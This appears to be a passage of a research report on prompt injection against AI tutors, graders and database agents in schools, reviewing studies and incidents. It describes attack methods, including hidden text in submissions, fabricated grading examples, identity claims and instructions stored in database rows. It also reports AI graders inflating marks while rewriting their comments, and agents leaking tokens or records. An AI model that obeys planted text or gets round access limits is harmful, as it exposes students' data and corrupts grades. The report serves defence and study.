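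### What 0 of 111 can establish

Three filters in the table blocked none of the 111 honest questions. If a filter's true false positive rate is *p* and the questions are independent, the chance that it blocks none of them is (1 − *p*)¹¹¹. That chance is about 33% at a true rate of 1%, and 5% at a true rate of about 2.7%. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate above 2.7%, but it does not distinguish a rate of 1% from zero. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 honest questions with no false positives.

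The same reasoning applies to the attacks that NeMo stopped. It let through 0 of 369, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. The paper gives a confidence interval from 0% to 0%, but only because its method resamples the test data, which contains no failures, so every resample has none either.

The test's design is probably a bigger problem than sampling error. Maiorano generated the messages with the help of an LLM and checked them by hand, because the tutoring application had no users yet. Real students' questions are messier, and an exhausted student who has tried everything and just wants to know how to fix her code sounds a lot like one who is trying to extract the solution. The test also covered only single messages, so it could not measure the layer that detects repeated attempts, and it did not include indirect injection.

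The four-layer filter let through 25.1% of the English attacks and 73.5% of the Portuguese ones. It stopped every English attack that tried to give the tutor a new role but none of the Portuguese versions, largely because it had too few Portuguese word patterns. A student who speaks a second language could find this gap by accident.

None of these figures shows what share of students would have got a solution. Maiorano sent the 171 attacks that passed the four-layer filter to GPT-4.1, with instructions to act as a tutor. The model provider's content filter rejected 71 of them, and the tutor refused or redirected the other 100. An automatic check found no code in the tutor's replies, though it may have missed subtle leaks. This is reassuring about the whole system, but the value of the four-layer filter is unclear because the 198 attacks it blocked never went to the tutor, which might have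 refused them all too. The attacks were also single messages, whereas the tutors in Zhao and colleagues' study usually gave in only after several turns.

### Filters and boundaries

A filter has to recognise hostile text, so it can miss attacks or block harmless requests. A boundary enforced by software outside the model avoids this problem because it limits what the agent can access, whatever the text says. If a student's agent can open only the records that she could open herself, an attack that gets past every filter still gives her no access to other records. A boundary can fail because of a bug or a wrong setting, but rewording the request does not cause that failure, and engineers can fix it once they find it.

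A filter's error rate is an average over a list of attacks, but an attacker needs only one that works. The nine attacks that passed NeMo's permissive setting would probably pass again. Once a student finds one and sends it to the whole class, it hardly matters that the filter stopped the other 360. Attackers who adapt their wording to a particular published filter have generally been able to defeat it. Retrying helps even without such tailoring. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface had a 78.6% success rate by the 200th attempt without safeguards, and still 57.1% with them.

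Schools have an advantage because the attacker has usually logged in under her own name, so a system can slow down or flag her account after several blocked messages. But students will also reword and resend honest questions that the filter wrongly blocked, so a flag is a better reason for a teacher to read the conversation than to penalize the student.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has argued for boundaries by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older problem. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a database command into, say, the name field of a web form, and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance and send the form's contents separately, so the database always treats them as data.

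An LLM has no inherent distinction between instructions and data, according to David C, an NCSC technical director, in the December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far. Training it to favour some text, marking the data and looking for attacks all try to impose that distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. He is especially wary of lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

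He advises putting more effort into limiting what the system can do, and assuming that an attacker who controls the model can use all of its tools. A school can test a student's agent by asking, for each tool, what would happen if the student could call it directly. If she could do no harm with any of them, direct injection gives her no access she should not have. If one of them can search every student's grades, the school needs to restrict that tool, however good the filter is.

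This test works for access but not for teaching rules, which a tutor can break without calling any tool.

### Resistance trained into the model

Enforcing teaching rules therefore depends heavily on the model itself, and models' measured resistance to attacks has improved quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, describes training it against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, the trained model failed on 0.01% of direct attacks and 0.21% of indirect attacks. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed on about 0.05% and 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

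These rates are per test attack, not the chance that someone breaks into a real system, and they rise when the attacker can try again. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, ran indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra in coding, tool use and computer use. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from a curated collection, so they were probably much better than most students could write, but students can copy good attacks from others.

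A failure rate of 0.01% on direct attacks would be excellent for a tutor. If students at a large university made 100,000 attempts in a year, each as effective as OpenAI's test attacks, about ten would succeed. Ten leaked homework answers would do almost no harm, but ten disclosures of other students' records would be serious. The same model could therefore be reliable enough to enforce a teaching rule but not to be the database's only safeguard against students.

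Even for teaching rules, OpenAI's tests are only indirect evidence. They measure whether a user can override an instruction, but a student may get what she wants without overriding one. When GPT-5 narrowed an answer to a number between 9 and 11, it followed its rule and still did most of the student's work. To learn how its tutor behaves, a school would have to test it on the school's own exercises, over whole conversations, and decide beforehand how much a hint can reveal before it counts as the answer.

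## Instructions hidden in submissions and other files

A student can also use indirect prompt injection by handing in a file that contains instructions for the agent. In education, researchers have studied this attack mainly in automatic graders, where the student's motive is obvious.

### From upload to the grader's context

*When AI Is Fooled* (Milani, Franzoni and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical workflow in which students write exam answers in a word processor and upload them to the university's e-learning platform. The teacher downloads the files and gives them to a chatbot with the grading criteria, the question and a sample answer. Unless the chatbot works from pictures of the pages, software extracts the text from each file and adds it to the context. The template in *Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, 2026) places the student's answer after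 the question and before the reference answer and the rubric. The model reads all of this as one text and returns a score with an explanation.

Text extraction usually keeps the words in a file but not their appearance, so the model receives white text on a white page like any other text. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists other ways to hide text, such as shrinking it to almost nothing, placing it beyond the edge of the page or covering it with an image. Hiding text takes very little skill. In Milani and colleagues' scenario, the student only has to copy and paste a paragraph and change its colour.

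Hidden text still affects recent agents. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) asked Claude and Codex to prepare worked answers to an Algebra II quiz. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. In one version of the PDF, both assistants also solved a sixth problem that was invisible on the page, even though they noticed something odd about the document. The extra problem was harmless, so they had little reason to refuse.

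The text that software extracts from a PDF can also differ from the visible page when the file contains no hidden text. A PDF stores one set of data for drawing each character and another for identifying it when someone searches or copies the text. The standard does not require the two to agree, so a page can show an R where software extracts an A. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) found 25 ways to make the visible page and the extracted text differ, including swapped letters and columns that software reads in the wrong order. They tested all 25 on seven commercial AI services, using models from March 2026. On every service, at least 12 made the model report something that was not on the page, and on GPT-5.4, 21 did.

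Stronger models did not necessarily do better. Three Anthropic models of quite different ability were all vulnerable to the same 15, which suggests that the problem lay in the software that prepares PDFs for them. The inserted text consisted of false statements and wrong answers rather than commands, so a filter that looks for hostile instructions would have missed it. A student could use the same method to show an AI grader sources or results that a teacher would not see on the page.

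Giving the model pictures of the pages is the best defence against these mismatches, because its input then roughly matches what the teacher sees. Gemini's web chat appeared to work this way. None of the 25 methods succeeded on it with documents of 1, 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of them succeeded, and the service gave the user no sign that it had changed how it processed the file. Liu and Ming think cost is the likely reason for the change. Few essays are that long, but a thesis or a portfolio can be. Pictures also don't protect against a visible instruction on page nine of an essay that the teacher only skims.

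Another option is to check the file before extracting its text. Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) point out in *CrackedPDFs* that converting a PDF to plain text may remove the evidence that a sentence was invisible. Their detector uses both the text and the structure of the file. It correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 test files, half of which contained hidden instructions. But they generated all of these files themselves, and they warn that the result does not show the detector would work on real documents.

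Scanners can also flag legitimate files. Liu and Ming's scanner takes less than a third of a second per file, but it raised a high-confidence warning about the fonts in 6.8% of 4,722 published academic papers.

### Who already hides text

There seems to be no count of how many students hide instructions in their work, and the nearest figure comes from hiring. Nordqvist (2026), in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*, reports that researchers found hidden instructions in about 1% of 200,000 CVs. At that rate, a course with 300 students would have about three such submissions per assignment, though students may well behave differently from job applicants.

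Some teachers exploit the same weakness to catch students who give their assignments to a chatbot. Jason Gibson, a history professor at Alcorn State University, added white text to a midterm question about the Industrial Revolution, telling any AI to include nonsense about Madagascar. According to TechSpot's *Professor's invisible prompt trap catches 32 students cheating on their midterm* (2026), 32 of his 35 students handed in answers that included it. In *Bringing the Inter- Back to Inter- Work in the Age of AI*, Tassoni describes planting similar instructions in a writing course and says he is not proud of it. The trap misses any student who reads the chatbot's answer before submitting it. It could also confuse a blind student whose screen reader reads the hidden text aloud.

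### Three ways to raise a mark

Li and colleagues ran the most detailed test of attacks on graders. They used 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science, with 100 real student answers to each. Five models graded the answers with and without an attack: GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the small open models Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers assumed a student who submits once, sees only the final score, and does not know the question or the rubric beforehand. The same attack text therefore had to work on every question. They counted an attack as successful if it raised the score at all. *GradingAttack* had instead measured the drop in a grader's accuracy, which also counts lowered marks that a student would not want.

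There were three types of attack. The first used five short, manually written instructions, including claims that the rubric had changed or that the grader was now playing a lenient teacher. In the second, another model wrote the attack text and repeatedly revised it based on the scores it produced on practice questions. The third used 32 fabricated grading examples, each with a question, an answer, full marks and a glowing explanation. One example had a blank answer, but its explanation praised the answer's technical detail.

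On average, the attacks succeeded 56.9% of the time. The machine-revised text was the least reliable, probably because the attacking model received only a score, which showed that an attempt had failed but not why.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant to these attacks. Handwritten orders and machine-revised text each raised fewer than 10% of its scores in every subject, and in some subjects they lowered the average score. But fabricated examples raised 20% of its scores in chemistry and 72% in essay writing.

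Li and colleagues call fabricated examples the strongest of the three families. Teachers often give automatic graders real examples of marked answers to show how strict to be, and fabricated examples exploit the grader's same ability to learn from them. They also contain no order to ignore the teacher. Li and colleagues link Claude's resistance to its strong safety training, which probably prepares a model better for an explicit order than for a set of generously marked examples. This would explain why Claude resisted the other two families but not fabricated examples, though the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

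The advantage of fabricated examples was that they worked to some extent on all five grading models, although handwritten instructions worked more often on Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B. The examples also take up far more room than an instruction of one or two sentences, so for short answers, a limit on the length of the extracted text might stop them. Li and colleagues did not try this.

### What the defences left over

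Li and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. Defensive instructions told the grader to treat the student's answer as untrusted, disregard common tricks or follow only the official rubric. A guard model screened each submission before the grader saw it. The best guard was PIGuard, which was built to detect prompt injection. The table shows the share of attacks that still raised the score with each defence.

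| Grader | Handwritten orders: instructions | Handwritten orders: PIGuard | Machine-revised text: instructions | Machine-revised text: PIGuard | Fabricated examples: instructions | Fabricated examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54.0% | 6.3% | 40.7% | 3.4% | 72.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.3% | 22.2% | 18.2% | 17.3% | 56.3% | 23.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.3% | 0.8% | 3.6% | 0.5% | 40.1% | 15.6% |
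| Qwen3 4B | 23.2% | 4.1% | 25.6% | 6.1% | 84.4% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9% | 7.0% | 20.1% | 10.7% | 72.7% | 18.2% |

The success rates don't measure how much the student gained, which varied widely between models. With defensive instructions in place, handwritten orders raised 54% of GPT-5 mini's scores, but the average gain was 10.5% of the scale, or about a third of a mark on a three-mark question. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gain was 55% of the scale, or more than a mark and a half.

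Defensive instructions require almost no extra resources, and they changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1% of the scale. Their position may matter. In Qwen3 4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the attack (roughly, how much weight it gives that text) by 54.5%. Two warnings placed after the answer reduced it by about 28% and 32%. These results come from one small model, and less attention to an attack does not guarantee a fairer mark.

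To calculate the figures for PIGuard, the researchers gave each answer it flagged the score that answer had received without the attack. This assumption is generous because a real grader would not have that score. Someone would have to remove the attack and run the grader again, or mark the answer by hand. Removing the attack is harder than noticing it, especially if the student has woven it into the answer.

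PIGuard's performance also varied by subject, from catching about half of the fabricated examples in earth science to more than 90% in chemistry. Another guard, OSS-Guard, caught 95.8% of the handwritten orders but only 3.3% of the fabricated examples, so a school that tested it only on well-known attacks would have greatly overestimated it.

PIGuard's results on handwritten orders imply about four false alarms per 1,000 honest answers. If 1% of submissions contained an attack, as with the CVs, PIGuard would catch about nine of the ten attacks in 1,000 submissions and wrongly flag about four honest students.

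### Why other studies found more or less

*This is an Excellent Paper*, a Wharton School study by Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), is more reassuring. The researchers ran about 40,000 grading trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers, inserting either one sentence or a long paragraph that demanded full marks at the beginning, middle or end. The attacks raised scores by only 2.6 percentage points on average on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, but by nearly 20 points on GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model.

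Milani and colleagues tested six popular chatbots, as they stood in August 2025, on 32 real answers to one exam question from a business course at Hong Kong Baptist University. The answers contained hidden instructions to award either a pass or a mark in the top band. When the chatbots graded answers one at a time, every attack reached its target. Instructions to award a top-band mark raised marks by about 4 to 6 points out of 12.

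The choice of model probably explains much of the difference between these results. Wanjura and colleagues' three resistant models were flagships, whereas Li and colleagues mostly tested smaller and cheaper models, and Milani and colleagues' chatbots were older. The studies agree fairly well where they overlap, since Claude models resisted plain demands for marks in both of the 2026 studies. A school grading thousands of answers will be tempted to use a cheap model, so its results may be closer to the less reassuring ones. Wanjura and colleagues also did not try fabricated examples, the one attack that worked well on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

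The attacks were also worded differently. Milani and colleagues refined their instruction in preliminary tests until the chatbots followed it reliably. In it, they named the student, claimed top priority for the instruction, and asked for comments that fitted the mark and did not mention the instruction. The Wharton trials used simpler text. The long paragraph had more than twice the effect of the single sentence on the stronger models, and up to six times the effect on GPT-4o mini.

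No position in the document was safe for every model. Gemini 3 Pro raised scores by more than 10 points when the long paragraph came at the beginning or in the middle of a research paper, but hardly at all when it came at the end. GPT-4o mini was most vulnerable at the end. A teacher who checks only the last page for odd text would therefore miss the placements that most affect Gemini 3 Pro.

The kind of work matters too, though the reasons are less clear. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable mainly on the longer research papers, while Li and colleagues found that fabricated examples worked on Claude much more often for essays than for chemistry answers. Perhaps a grader has less room to be generous when the rubric requires particular facts than when it rewards good writing. Neither study isolated the effect of the rubric, and the essays differed from the chemistry answers in other ways, such as length.

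Milani and colleagues also had the chatbots grade the whole class in one session. Attacks aimed at the top band then succeeded between 9% and 63% of the time, depending on the chatbot, and raised marks by about 0.4 to 2 points. The researchers write that grading this way amplifies the distortion, but by their own figures marks rose less than when answers were graded separately. The explanations did become less consistent with the marks, and some chatbots repeated the same comment for different students. General leniency may partly explain the smaller rise, because four of the six chatbots failed nobody when they graded the class together. The study used one question and 32 answers, so it is hard to know how far these rates would apply elsewhere.

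A teacher who reviews the results may see no sign of an attack. In the Wharton trials, the stronger models mentioned an injection only 1.4% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 0.1% of trials even though the injections hardly affected it. When an attack works, the comments may change to fit the inflated score. In an example from Milani and colleagues, Copilot raised one answer from 3 to 9 out of 12 and replaced its criticism of an incomplete analysis with a remark that the answer covered the key points. DeepSeek also gave that answer a 9, but still described it as critically underdeveloped. A teacher reading the comments would catch DeepSeek's mistake but probably not Copilot's.

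### One grader in two versions

Suppose a student hides an instruction in a lab report and the AI grader follows it. If the grader can only read that report and return a score with a comment, the worst direct result is one wrong score and a misleading comment. This is still unfair to other students, especially if the course ranks them against each other, and it gives the teacher a false picture of what the class has learned.

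If the school also lets the same model write marks to the gradebook and open other course files to check for copied work, a hidden instruction can do more than get the attacker a good mark. It could make the agent paste parts of a classmate's report into the attacker's feedback, or lower the classmate's mark. The agent would then be a confused deputy, because the attacker would be using its login to reach records that students cannot.

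None of the three studies gave its grader any tools, so the danger in this second version is an inference from two separate findings. Hidden text can change what a grader returns, and injected text can make an agent call tools for a purpose its user never intended, as in Kurakin and colleagues' tests.

The success rates from the grading studies probably do not apply to attacks that tell an agent to open a classmate's file. Opening the file is more obviously wrong than marking generously, so a model may refuse more often. Fabricated examples, which worked well on scores, shift a judgement about quality and do not tell the agent to do anything. However, an attacker who wants a classmate's data needs to succeed only once.

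A grader without tools might still reveal one student's work to another if it reads the whole class's reports in one session. All the reports are then in its context, and an instruction in one might make it include passages from another in the feedback. This too is an inference. A school can avoid the problem by grading each report in a fresh session.

Software can limit the danger of letting a model write marks to the gradebook. It can set the student and the assignment before the model reads the report, and accept only a number within the allowed range as the model's output. A hidden instruction could still get its author a better mark, but it could not change anyone else's.

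### Tutors that read a student's workspace

Programming tutors read files to see where the student is stuck. SENSAI, a tutor for cybersecurity exercises, sends the model each question along with the student's latest saved file and terminal history (the commands the student typed and their output). *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026) covers its use in a university course in spring 2025, where 309 students sent it 142,526 queries. The students could stop SENSAI from sending their files and history, but rarely did.

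This access makes the tutor more useful because students do not have to describe their work so far. The designers also sensibly gave SENSAI no access to the solutions, so students cannot extract them from its context, and made it start afresh with each exercise. Students asked directly for a solution in only 3.5% of queries.

Most of what SENSAI reads comes from the student, but a workspace also contains other people's text. If she opens a downloaded file in the terminal or runs someone else's program, the output becomes part of the history sent to the model. Cybersecurity students do this constantly, because much of their work is examining unfamiliar programs and network traffic.

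Tompkins and colleagues measured how students used the SENSAI tutor but did not test whether it could be attacked, so the risk here is again an inference. Hostile text in the terminal might lead SENSAI to give bad advice. They say that it only replies and does not run commands, but a student who trusts it might run a harmful command it recommends. The terminal history can also contain passwords or access keys, which would then be sent to the company that runs the model.

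### When the limit on files has a hole in it

A more capable tutor might choose which files to open. The usual safeguard is to limit it to one folder and have ordinary software block any request outside that folder. This boundary works only if the software correctly identifies which requests fall outside the folder.

In 2025, researchers reported two flaws of this kind in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP server, a general-purpose tool that lets an agent read and edit files. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Filesystem MCP Server* describes one of them. The tool checked only whether the requested path, the address of a file or folder on a disk, began with the same characters as the path of the allowed folder. If an AI tutor were allowed to open only the folder "students/ana", the tool would also have let it open "students/anabel", because the second path starts with the first. The security company Cymulate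 found the same flaw.

Cymulate also reported a flaw involving symbolic links, which are entries in a folder that point to a file or folder elsewhere. A link inside Ana's folder can lead anywhere on the disk. An attacker could use such a link to read and change sensitive files and even run programs. A safer check follows any links to find where a path leads, then compares whole folder names rather than the first few characters.

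A student might exploit flaws like these by hiding an instruction in a file the agent reads, telling it to request a path just outside its folder. No such case appears on record. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) listed no known exploitation of the link flaw when it published the entry in July 2025. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the path-comparison flaw as high severity (7.3 out of 10) in *CVE-2025-53110* (2025).

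Anthropic fixed both flaws in the same update, but a school that installed the tool before July 2025 and never updated it would still have both.

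## Database queries made on a user's behalf

A tool that opens files can check where a path leads before it opens anything. Databases are harder to protect because a single query can combine many tables and return thousands of people's records.

### From a question to a query and back

Suppose a student asks a university's assistant what she got on the chemistry midterm. Software adds her question to the model's context, along with the schema, a list of the database's tables and columns. The model writes a query:

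`SELECT score FROM grades WHERE student_id = 4117 AND exam = 'Chemistry midterm'`

Ordinary software logs in to the database under an account and submits the query. The database checks the account's rights and returns the matching rows, which enter the context like any other tool result.

The most important factor is the account the agent uses to query the database. It could carry the student's own rights, but in many deployments it is a service account, which belongs to the software and often has wider rights than the person using it. The condition `student_id = 4117`, which the model wrote, is then the only thing that limits the student to her own grade. If she persuades the model to leave it out, the database will return everyone's midterm scores, because the service account may read every grade. This makes the agent a confused deputy. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues,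 2026) points out that the database cannot identify the person behind a query, so it cannot apply that person's limits.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that the vulnerability in attacks like this is usually in a component that accepts the model's output without checking it, and that the model only passes the attacker's influence to that component. In their tests, which involved web requests rather than databases, some models were much easier to exploit than others. A better model would therefore make the student's trick less likely to work, but the service account could still read every grade.

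An agent that queries a database for a user can fail in four main ways. It can run a query that the user has no right to make, follow instructions that someone has stored in a row, reveal a secret through several queries that are each permitted, or overload the server.

### Asking for records the user may not see

*From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2023, provides the early evidence. It uses the term prompt-to-SQL injection for attacks that lead a model to write a harmful query. The researchers used LangChain, a popular toolkit for LLM applications, to build a job-listing website with a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and had full rights over the database. With LangChain's default prompt, anyone could ask the chatbot to delete a table, change another user's phone number or list every user's details, and it complied in all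 30 runs of each attack.

The researchers then added rules to the prompt, including one that allowed only queries that read data. The model refused a direct request to ignore this rule, but it complied every time when the message contained a fabricated record of the chatbot carrying out the same request.

Another rule gave the model the current user's ID number and limited it to that user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for a record belonging to both users at once, which matched nothing. But when user 1 claimed to be user 2, the model returned the address. GPT-4 and the other models tested also broke both rules. These models are all obsolete now, and such simple tricks would probably fail more often today. But an application still has the same weakness if it relies on the model to restrict queries to the current user's data.

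Pandora, an experimental agent from the security company Trend Micro, had somewhat stronger rules. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, Park describes an attacker who wanted employee records that the prompts explicitly put off limits. After a direct request failed, the attacker worked out the name of the employee table and gave the model several example questions and answers that linked his own name to restricted tables. He also repeatedly claimed, falsely, that all the data was about him, and the model queried the tables. The fabricated examples that fooled AI graders worked in a similar way. Park shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed.

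Another approach is to limit the agent's tools. *A Generative Security Application Engineering Curriculum* (Feng and Baker-Robinson, 2025) describes an exercise from a course at Portland State University. Students first use an agent that can run any SQL. It can look up a user's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, but it will also delete the whole table of users on request. Students then use an agent that can run only one fixed query, which looks up the hash for a given username. Ordinary code rejects any username that contains characters other than letters and digits, so users can't insert a second command.

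The restricted agent cannot delete anything, but it would still be unsafe to use with grades because the model supplies the username and nothing checks that it belongs to the person asking. A student could ask for a classmate's record and get it. To prevent this, the software would have to take the student's identity from the login and not let the model change it.

### Leaving the access rules to the model

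Another option is to tell the model what each role may see and rely on it to refuse everything else. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested this on 53 databases from the existing benchmarks Spider, BIRD and the harder LiveSQLBench. An LLM generated plausible roles for each database, and human experts reviewed them. Pairing these roles with the benchmarks' questions produced 21,502 cases.

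In this benchmark, a permission consists of a table, a column and an operation, such as reading the score column of the grades table. If Perm(*Y*) is the set of permissions that query *Y* needs, and Π*ᵣ* is the set that role *r* has, the query is allowed only if

Perm(*Y*) ⊆ Π*ᵣ*

The user's role must have every permission that the query needs. Suppose an adviser may read names and enrolments but not scores. Listing the chemistry students who scored below 50 requires all three, so the model should refuse her request. The rule also covers columns that a query uses only to filter or sort, since a list of students who scored below 50 reveals something about their scores even if it shows only names.

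The table gives the share of all cases in which a model wrote a query that broke the rules.

| Model | Spider | BIRD | LiveSQLBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.6% | 10.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 7.7% | 13.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoning | 2.1% | 8.8% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.9% | 21.2% | 35.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Coder | 33.6% | 49.9% | 45.2% |
| Snowflake R1 7B | 48.7% | 65.1% | 82.0% |

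These rates include questions that the role was entitled to ask, so they understate the problem. About 65% of the BIRD cases called for a refusal, so GPT-5 may have written queries for as many as one in six forbidden questions. Snowflake's model, which specialises in SQL, hardly ever refused. Violations became more common as questions required more tables, which is worrying for student records because they usually span many linked tables. All six models date from 2025, and current ones probably do better.

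Removing the forbidden columns from the schema had mixed effects. On BIRD, it cut DeepSeek V3.2 Coder's violation rate from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. GPT-5 mini sometimes guessed the names of hidden columns, often correctly. More often, it built an answer from the columns it could see when it should have refused. An adviser who asked for failing students might get a list based on attendance, with no warning that the agent had no access to scores. Hiding columns mostly replaced leaks with wrong answers, since fewer forbidden queries would have returned the right data.

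Fei and Yang report that Snowflake's model often concluded that it should refuse a request, then wrote a query anyway. They connect this to the "refusal cliff", a pattern in which a reasoning model's intention to refuse disappears just before its final answer. In their example, a user asks the model to mark some audit records as overdue, which the user's role does not permit. The model works out that this requires changing the records, but its final query only reads them. The reasoning printed in the paper never mentions the role's permissions, so the example better illustrates a model abandoning its own conclusion than one knowingly breaking a rule. A safety check should examine the final query, because the reasoning may not match it.

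The benchmark mainly tests access to columns, whereas schools often need to restrict rows. For example, every student may read the score column, but only in her own rows. Fei and Yang tested row restrictions in a small study of 298 cases. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.2% of them and wrongly refused in 9.2%, while DeepSeek V3.2 Coder broke them in about half. The study is too small to support firm conclusions, but it suggests that a cautious model would wrongly refuse quite a few honest users and still let some forbidden queries through.

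A second model can check the first one's query. In *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) compared this arrangement with a single model and with models they fine-tuned to follow permissions. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rises when a model refuses forbidden questions and falls when it refuses permitted ones. On the BIRD benchmark, adding a checker raised GPT-4o mini's score from 0.70 to 0.85. With the checker, the model refused 95% of forbidden questions, but more than a fifth of its refusals were of permitted questions. The checker's score also fell from 0.90 on short policies to 0.69 on long ones, and a university's access policy is likely to be long.

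In both studies, fine-tuning worked best on familiar databases. Klisura and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a small open model, on Spider. It scored 0.93 on other Spider questions but only 0.66 on BIRD. Fei and Yang cut another model's violation rate on Spider from 37% to 4% by fine-tuning it, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from less than 1% to 20%. The two studies' scores are not directly comparable because the studies used different roles and measures.

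Both teams used ordinary software to decide which queries were allowed. Similar software could block a forbidden query before it runs, and databases already have their own permission checks. Fei and Yang's benchmark measures whether the agent can recognise a forbidden question early or find a permitted way to answer it. If it can do neither, the database may still protect the data, but the user gets an error message with no explanation. Fei and Yang do not propose replacing the existing checks with a model.

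### Instructions stored in rows

An attack can succeed even when the person asking the question is honest. In one of Pedro and colleagues' tests, the attacker put instructions in the description of a job posting. When another user asked for job descriptions, the chatbot read the posting and replied that there were no jobs. The attack worked in every run when the chatbot could make only one query per question, and in 60% of runs when the chatbot was an agent that could make several.

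But the agent was open to a more serious attack. Another posting contained instructions to replace a user's email address with the attacker's, then answer the original question as if nothing had happened. The agent followed them in every run on GPT-3.5, but the researchers could not reproduce the attack on GPT-4. The attack needed at least two queries, so it was impossible on the simpler chatbot.

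School databases contain a lot of text that students write, such as reasons for extension requests, comments in course evaluations and answers on application forms. If a registrar's agent summarises this month's extension requests, it reads what every student wrote in them. In Park's version of the attack on Pandora, a company employee asks for a customer's purchase record, and a hidden instruction in the customer's feedback makes the agent email colleagues a fake security notice with a link to a malicious site. The colleagues have more reason to trust the email because it looks internal.

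A demonstration in July 2025 combined stored instructions with a service account. It involved Supabase, which provides databases for applications and an MCP server through which coding agents can query them. Willison's *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* describes the scenario, which came from researchers at General Analysis. A developer asks the coding tool Cursor to show the latest support tickets. One ticket, submitted by an attacker, contains instructions for the agent. The agent follows them, reading a private table of access tokens, which work much like passwords for other services, and adding the tokens to the ticket as a new message that the attacker can read.

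The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user's query can return or change, but the agent was using a service account that was exempt from it. Willison notes that this one MCP server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Read-only access would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket, but he still considers it very risky. The agent could read the tokens and might have another tool that could send them out.

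Supabase replied that September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which accepts that connecting an agent to a live database without further safeguards can expose private data. It disputes that the MCP server bypasses row-level security, but concedes that the server had higher privileges in this case. It also says that no customer had reported such a leak. The point about row-level security is technically fair, since the rules worked as designed for the accounts they covered, but they would not stop a student's records from leaking through an exempt account.

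Supabase had already tried wrapping query results in warnings not to follow any commands inside them, and had experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. It found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. It recommends that a person approve every tool call, but warns that people will tire of doing so. Its main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live data an organisation relies on. Its current documentation repeats this advice and says the MCP server is only for development and testing.

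A school can easily follow this advice while developing an agent by using records of invented students. But many education agents are useful only because they answer questions about current records, and these agents need a much narrower database connection than the one in the Supabase demonstration.

### Fourteen attacks on six systems

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest test of such agents and traced attacks on database agents to eight weaknesses. Three concern access: the agent connects through an account with too many rights, fails to retain its rules during a long session, and does not track what its answers reveal when combined. Two concern trust: the agent does not check where data came from and has no rule for choosing between conflicting sources. The other three waste resources: the agent sets no limit on the resources a query can use, runs endless chains of queries, and repeatedly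 tries to reconcile results from different software.

The researchers turned these weaknesses into 14 attack techniques and prepared 25 attacks for each. They tested four open-source systems and two commercial ones, Databricks Genie Code and Google's agent for its BigQuery database service. The table shows attack success rates, with the lowest and highest for the open-source systems. Three techniques did not apply to the BigQuery agent, which supports only SQL.

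| Technique | Open-source systems | Databricks | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands planted in data end up in a query | 0–48% | 0% | 24% |
| Program code planted in data runs | 16–68% | 0% | n/a |
| The agent forgets a rule in a long session | 0–64% | 0% | 24% |
| Planted text claims wider access rights | 24–56% | 0% | 0% |
| The user combines permitted queries | 8–44% | 0% | 12% |
| The agent combines permitted queries itself | 20–40% | 4% | 12% |
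| False facts in data fields distort answers | 0–40% | 24% | 8% |
| False content spreads from an uploaded file | 8–76% | 44% | n/a |
| A planted document overrides the database | 0–100% | 80% | 84% |
| A forged policy overrides the real one | 8–68% | 80% | 88% |
| One query is extremely costly | 4–60% | 24% | 12% |
| The agent keeps reconciling SQL with Python | 12–20% | 40% | n/a |
| The agent pursues many pointless leads | 4–68% | 76% | 16% |
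| The agent searches in circles | 0–56% | 80% | 0% |

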